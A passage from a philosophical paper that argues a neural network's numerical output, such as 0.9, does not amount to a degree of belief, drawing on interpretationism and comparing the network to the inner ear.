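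This requirement would exclude beliefs but not an accuracy aim, which needs no conscious goal. Even on less demanding views, having a belief takes more than having a function. On interpretationism, which Lederman and Mahowald think could solve the problem of new names, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The hypothesis must make accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and those predictions must be easy to work out. So even if the network had an accuracy function of its own, that would not be enough to make its 0.9 a degree of belief. The inner ear, for example, has no beliefs, although it has the function of signalling accurately how the head is moving.
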